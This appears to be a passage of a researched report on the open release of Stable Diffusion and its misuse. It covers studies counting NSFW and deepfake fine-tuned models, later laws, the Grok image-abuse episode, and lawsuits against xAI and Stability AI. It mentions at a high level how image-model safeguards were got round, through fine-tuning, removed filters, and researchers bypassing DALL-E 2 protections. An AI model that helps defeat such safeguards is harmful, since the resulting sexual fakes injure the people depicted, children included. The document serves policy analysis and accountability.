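In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested the models as Stability AI had released them and got a different ranking. They collected 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images, most of them sexual, from sources including 4chan and a public collection of users' prompts. They generated ten images per prompt with each of SD 1.5, SD 2.1 and SDXL, 40,020 in all, and ran them through Stable Diffusion's own safety classifier. On average it flagged 20.9 per cent of the images from SD 1.5, 14.4 per cent from SD 2.1 and 11.3 per cent from SDXL. The classifier is imperfect, but the researchers chose it after comparing several with human judgements. Two of the researchers also looked through images from prompts on which the later models had scored better, and saw nudity gradually disappear.

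Unaltered, SDXL produced the least NSFW content of the three, but the models built on it included the highest proportion of NSFW ones. These findings are compatible because Wu and colleagues measured what a person gets by typing a prompt into the original model, while the Civitai counts depend on what people chose to build. For that purpose, a base model's default behaviour matters less than its image quality and how easily it can be fine-tuned. SDXL produced good images of people, so it was worth fine-tuning. SD 2.x produced fewer sexual images than SD 1.5 and was also a less attractive starting point for nearly everything else.

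Kamachee and colleagues think that Stability AI went back to training on NSFW content for SDXL after the backlash, while Wu and colleagues speculate that it applied a filter similar to the one for SD 2.1. Neither group could check, because Stability AI had not disclosed what it did. If SDXL was trained on unfiltered data, the three generations fit the theory that filtering discourages misuse. But if the data was filtered, people built 19,015 NSFW models on a filtered base, and the small number for SD 2.x must be due much more to its unpopularity.

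### Counts of the fine-tuned models

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) counted models fine-tuned to depict particular individuals. They collected every model that Civitai's users had tagged "Celebrity", examined Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Civitai and Hugging Face in more detail, and compared their findings with the sites' rules. (Flux is a newer family of open-weight image models from Black Forest Labs.) They identified almost 35,000 deepfake models, which people had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 that they analysed closely, 96 per cent depicted women. Some models tagged "Celebrity" depicted Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers generated no images and judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. Many of these pointed to sexual use, but the 35,000 also include models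 meant for other kinds of picture. One download may lead to no images or to thousands, and the count excludes models shared privately.

Wang, Xu and Lin published a broader census, *Monet*, in September 2026. They searched eight model-sharing platforms with 99 keywords taken from the platforms' own lists of prohibited or restricted content. Using a language model to read the descriptions, they identified 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for producing such content. They counted copies on different platforms separately, so the number of distinct models was lower. Human experts checked a sample of 500 and found that the language model had classified 90 per cent correctly. About 76 per cent of the image models were for sexual or nude content, and 38 per cent were for characters or other material that might infringe intellectual property, with some models in both groups. The researchers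 put 1,105 models in a category for sexual content involving minors. They found only 935 models of real people, compared with 35,000 in *Deepfakes on Demand*. The keyword search probably missed many that carried only a person's name, and Civitai had banned models of real people in 2025.

In the census, 4,812 of the models whose makers named a base still used SD 1.x or 2.x, which by then were more than three years old. Another 12,696, more than half of those with a named base, used one of two model families derived from SDXL. Many of the harmful models were therefore at least two steps removed from anything Stability AI had published, because someone had turned SDXL into a new base and others had then fine-tuned that base.

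None of these researchers counted victims. The closest figure in *Video Deepfake Abuse* comes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that receives reports of online child abuse. Its reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. These reports cover grooming guides and other misuse as well as images, and they don't identify the model used, so nobody can calculate Stable Diffusion's share. Kamachee and colleagues say that some researchers got past the safeguards on DALL-E 2, whose weights were private, but they know of no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII of particular people at scale. The later misuse of xAI's Grok showed that private weights are not enough by themselves to prevent misuse.

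### What a careful developer can still achieve

One reason for pessimism is that people who want the older weights can still get them. According to Hawkins and colleagues, people were downloading SD 1.5 from Hugging Face more than three million times a month in early 2025. Fine-tuned models may also remain available after a platform removes them. Wang and colleagues found that 12 per cent of the models in their census could still be obtained through an archive site after the original platform had banned them.

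Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reply that a safeguard can reduce harm without stopping everyone. Many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and a teenager who would type a classmate's name into an easy app may not spend an evening learning to fine-tune a model. The researchers compare this with online piracy. Pirated films never disappeared, but one study found that legal sales rose by 11 to 14 per cent when search engines removed links to pirated copies. They add that early decisions have lasting effects because the first widely available tools shape what people build afterwards.

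The reply seems right about obstacles in general but weaker for a single developer. Removing links from a search engine makes piracy harder for everyone who uses it, but SD 1.5 was still just as easy to get after Stability AI filtered SD 2.0. A careful developer can withhold only what a new model does better than the old ones, which may be very little for a slightly better image generator. Withholding matters much more when the new model can do something the old ones could not, which is why Kamachee and colleagues direct their argument at video, where good open-weight models were still new.

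Their video evidence also shows that filtering training data can achieve little. Alibaba reported that it had screened all the training data for its Wan 2.1 model for NSFW content. Wan models nevertheless accounted for about 62 per cent of the NSFW results when the researchers searched for ten video model families on Civitai and an archive of it. Alibaba did not explain how strict its filter was, so the fault could lie in that filter or in filtering as a method. Developers can also train a finished model to lose an ability. Most such methods are brittle, though in one 2025 experiment a model resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on NSFW content while still learning from harmless images.

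That would stop a casual user, but perhaps not a patient one with a good graphics card. If one patient user uploads an altered model, anyone else, even a teenager, can avoid the protection just by downloading it. The protection lasts only if the platforms where people look for such models refuse to host them.

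## How law and release practice responded, 2023 to 2026

Eshoo did not get export controls on published weights. The Biden administration studied the question and decided not to restrict open-weight models for the time being, and the Trump administration later encouraged them. Legislators and courts instead targeted the people who make abusive images, the tools made for that purpose, and the companies behind those tools.

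### Federal policy on published weights

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Stable Diffusion was too small to qualify. In its submission to the inquiry, *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), Stability AI said its image models had about 800 million to 8 billion weights. The definition suited large language models and dangers such as biological weapons better than sexual fakes, although the department's report also covered sexual fakes.

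Stability AI told the department that a base model is only one part of a supply chain in which other people fine-tune it, host it and build it into applications. It said the original developer may see or control little of what they do, so several parties may have to share responsibility for preventing harm. This is accurate, but it is a weak excuse, because a developer gives up that control by publishing the weights. The company also reported that 1,417 outside developers had put 2,036 versions of SDXL on Hugging Face by February 2024. People clearly found the model worth building on, though we can't tell from the count what the versions were for.

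The department published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 30 July 2024. The department found too little evidence either to justify restricting published weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government first collect evidence of the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Eshoo, by contrast, had wanted action in 2022 on harms she called plausible and probable.

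In January 2025, the Commerce Department introduced export controls on model weights in a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but exempted weights that the developer had published. The department reasoned that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now. Even without the exemption, the rule would not have covered Stable Diffusion, because training it took hundreds of times less computation than the threshold. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

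President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, released that July, left the decision to publish weights to developers and called for a supportive environment for open models. One measure to support them was to give researchers more computing power through the National AI Research Resource. The resource grew out of legislation that Eshoo had cited in her 2022 letter, and she had seen it as a way to discourage unsafe releases.

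### Eshoo's letter against SB 1047

By August 2024, Eshoo had come to defend open models. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic misuse, including misuse of modified versions. On 15 August, Eshoo and seven other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom with concerns about the bill. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) asked the speaker of the State Assembly not to approve it. They called openness "critical to the transparency and safety of these systems" and warned that the bill would push developers towards closed models and make it harder for small firms to compete. They also thought that restrictions in California would achieve little, because someone could publish the same model in another state and Californians could download it.

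That last argument also applies to Eshoo's earlier request, since Americans could download a model published by a developer outside the reach of American export controls. Her view of biological risks had also changed. In October 2022 she had warned the White House about AI systems that could design lethal molecules, but in 2024 she and Lofgren wanted federal rules to concentrate on the physical tools needed to make such weapons.

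Eshoo's criticism of SB 1047 was partly consistent with her earlier complaint about Stable Diffusion's release. She and Lofgren objected that the bill dealt with "speculative misuse over demonstratable misuse", and gave non-consensual pornography as an example of the demonstrable kind. They said they would support a more targeted approach to real harms, but did not say what it should be. The bill would not have covered Stable Diffusion, which had cost about $600,000 to train, because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million. Newsom vetoed it that September.

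### The marginal-risk test

Much of the federal debate concerned marginal risk, the question behind Khurana's comparison with Photoshop. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a six-step test. The steps below are a rough application of that test to sexual images of real people, using the history that Kamachee and colleagues assembled.

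1. Name the threat precisely. A person with little technical skill makes a convincing sexual picture of someone they know and passes it round.
2. Describe the risk that existed without open models. Photoshop could produce such pictures but took time and experience. AI tools for undressing people in photographs spread from 2017, with limited flexibility and uneven realism.
3. Describe the defences that existed. Websites could delete pictures that victims reported and block copies of known ones, but matching against known images does not catch a newly generated one. Few American states had laws on sexual deepfakes in 2022.
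4. Look for evidence that open models added to the risk. One monitoring firm estimated that online threads about making such images of private individuals rose by 400 per cent between 2022 and 2023. Another found that 34 providers of synthetic intimate images had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023.
5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk. A software company can repair a flaw that an AI system finds, but a victim has no equivalent repair, and proving that a picture is fake does not undo the humiliation.
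6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Nobody has counted the victims, and another developer might soon have published a similar model.

The early versions of Stable Diffusion do badly on this test. The year-on-year figures in the fourth step are the weakest part of the case, because they cannot separate the effect of open weights from the general rise of AI. How people made the images is better evidence. Kamachee and colleagues say that early misuse mostly targeted celebrities, and that it reached private individuals once people could fine-tune a model on a few photographs or use a simple application built on it. Both the fine-tuning and the applications relied heavily on the published weights.

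The result depends heavily on when someone applies the test. A developer releasing a still-image model in 2026 can argue that it adds little because abusers already have SD 1.5. If every developer makes this argument in turn, each release can pass while the total harm keeps growing. The argument did not yet apply to video, where the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse imagery, found 3,440 photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

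Kamachee and colleagues blamed developers who trained models without effective filtering, left out later safeguards, and then published the weights. They did not conclude that every video model should stay closed. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the paper, works at EleutherAI, which publishes its own language models. A person can evidently support open release in general and still think that image and video developers owe the public more than Stability AI provided in 2022.

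### Laws on images, tools and hosts

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which was still a bill when Axios' *Why the DEFIANCE Act could pass this Congress* (2024) described it, on 19 May 2025. The Act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI. It also gave websites that host users' content a year to set up a removal process. Since May 2026 they have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC, the agency Casper and colleagues had looked to in 2022, can act against those that do not.

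The Act gives victims a remedy whichever model was used, but only after an image is published. A person who makes a sexual fake of an adult and keeps it on their own computer does not commit the new crime. The removal duty concerns images, so it does not seem to require a model-sharing platform to delete a model fine-tuned to depict the victim. The DEFIANCE Act would have let victims sue those responsible for the fakes. Axios thought it had a good chance of passing because it targeted perpetrators and did not change technology companies' legal immunity. The Senate passed it in 2024, but the House did not before that Congress ended.

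British ministers went further by targeting the tools themselves. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to generate CSAM, with up to five years in prison. This resembles the exception Khurana had allowed for tools made to do harm. The offence covers people who adapt a general model for abuse, but not the company that published the original. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. In the United States, Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026) mentions a new Minnesota law banning "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into explicit fakes.

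Model-sharing platforms have acted unevenly and mostly under their own rules. In August 2024 Runway deleted its copy of SD 1.5 from Hugging Face, but other people's copies remained. The next month David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, told a Senate subcommittee that Hugging Face still hosted versions of the model. According to Axios, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face replied that she had not known the company was still hosting derivative models, and that this was an example of why companies needed the government's help. Civitai did not ban models of real people until 2025.

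Even a willing platform has trouble finding abusive models. Platforms usually judge LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt image models, by their descriptions, tags, user reports and sample pictures. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute examined 63,288 of these files and found that the accompanying information was often incomplete and that uploaders could write what they liked. Generating test pictures from a model suspected of producing CSAM may itself be a crime, so the researchers are developing a way to screen the files without producing any images.

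### Grok and the limits of gated access

The best-known misuse of an image generator in this period involved Grok, a chatbot whose image tools people use through its maker's own services, not through open weights. Its maker was Elon Musk's company xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX and changed its name. According to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), xAI gave all users tools for generating and editing images in December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including 23,000 of apparent children. That estimate, cited in Lieff Cabraser's *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation* (2026), works out at around 190 images a minute.

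All of those pictures came from computers that xAI controlled, so the company could have refused the requests. Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar lawsuits against xAI on 23 November 2026. Virginia's attorney general alleged that xAI had removed standard safeguards to attract users. The company said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that people who try to make such material should face prosecution. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* that xAI has also argued that users, not the company, generated the images. Mostaque had said much the same about Stable Diffusion, but the argument is weaker for xAI because it carried out each request itself.

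Unlike Stability AI, xAI could change its tool for all users after releasing it. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) says that Google, OpenAI and xAI all updated their tools in 2025 in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis. When reporters made such a request in the summer of 2026, Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused and the free version of Grok returned an error.

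Gated access should also help the police, because the operator has records of who asked for what. But one woman's allegations, if true, show that the operator may not hand those records over. According to Michigan Public, she says her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from one photograph taken when she was about eleven. She alleges that xAI's report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children left out the abusive images and his IP address, and that the company did not supply the address despite repeated official requests.

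### The class action against Stability AI

That woman is one of five plaintiffs in a proposed class action in federal court in California. Three young people from Tennessee brought the case against xAI in March 2026. In July their lawyers added two plaintiffs with claims against xAI and extended the original three plaintiffs' claims to Stability AI. Those three allege that a man used a phone app to turn real photographs of them into CSAM, and that the app relied on Stability AI's image tools. The proposed class against Stability AI would cover everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs were misused in this way through apps built on its models.

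The plaintiffs are suing under Masha's Law, the Trafficking Victims Protection Act and state law, according to Lieff Cabraser, one of the two law firms bringing the case. Masha's Law lets victims of certain federal child exploitation crimes sue for damages. Under the trafficking statute, victims can also sue those who knowingly benefit from a trafficking venture. The other claims include negligence, defective product design and public nuisance. The plaintiffs want money and a court order requiring better safeguards.

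The plaintiffs make two main accusations against Stability AI. The first is that it released Stable Diffusion 1.0 knowing that the training data contained CSAM, which may be hard to prove because Thiel's audit came more than a year after the release. The second, that misuse was foreseeable, is the stronger argument. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* quotes their claim that a model able to make sexually explicit images "would foreseeably be used to generate CSAM" without safeguards in the model. Mostaque had told users nearly the same thing when he defended SD 2.0's filter.

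The second accusation is that Stability AI dropped SD 2.0's restrictions from its next release because they had made the model unpopular. The company told NPR that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong" and that it had put robust safeguards in place. The public evidence is mixed. SDXL attracted far more sexual fine-tuning than SD 2.x but produced fewer unsafe images when unaltered, and outsiders do not know how the company filtered its training data. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs may be able to obtain internal records that would show whether the accusation is true.

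The plaintiffs also have to connect the release to the harm. If the man's application used SD 1.5, a later decision about SDXL cannot have caused what he did with it, and Runway, not Stability AI, published SD 1.5. Stability AI could also argue that the application's developer stood between the company and the crime. The plaintiffs answer that such applications were a predictable result of releasing the models without adequate safeguards.

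All of this remained allegation in early December 2026, and no ruling on the claims against Stability AI had been reported. In a separate case that September, a judge refused to pause a suit by women against xAI or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The decision was procedural and did not settle whether xAI was liable.

### Release practice in late 2026

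Stability AI still publishes weights, but with more conditions than in 2022. The licence it introduced in July 2024 is free for individuals and for organisations with less than $1 million in annual revenue, while larger businesses must pay for commercial use. A year later the company changed its acceptable-use policy to prohibit sexually explicit content generally. These terms are as hard to enforce against private users as the OpenRAIL-M licence was, and they do not bind people who still use the 2022 models.

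Stability AI now says more about its training data. In its annual integrity report, the company says it filters the data with NSFW classifiers and does not collect from adult websites. It has also compared a subset of its current data with lists of known abuse images and found no matches. This is an improvement on using LAION-5B without such a check, but the comparison covers only part of the data.

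Rombach and Esser, who led the original research, later co-founded Black Forest Labs, which develops the Flux models. The company published early results from outside evaluations of its protections against non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). Kamachee and colleagues found no public report that Stability AI had tested its first model for such abuse before release.

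The wider argument over open weights has moved to language models and cyberattacks. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising an MIT Technology Review article, Anthropic argued in a September 2026 report that GLM-5.3, a model the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August, posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and change it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia wants the United States to develop more open models. Both men have commercial interests in the dispute, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and closed ones.

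The arguments are largely the same as in 2022. Supporters of open release warn about concentrated power, and critics warn that nobody can recall a released model. But the possible damage is now larger, and open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. American lawmakers also have less influence than Eshoo hoped for in 2022, because Z.ai can publish its models from China regardless of what US law requires of American companies.
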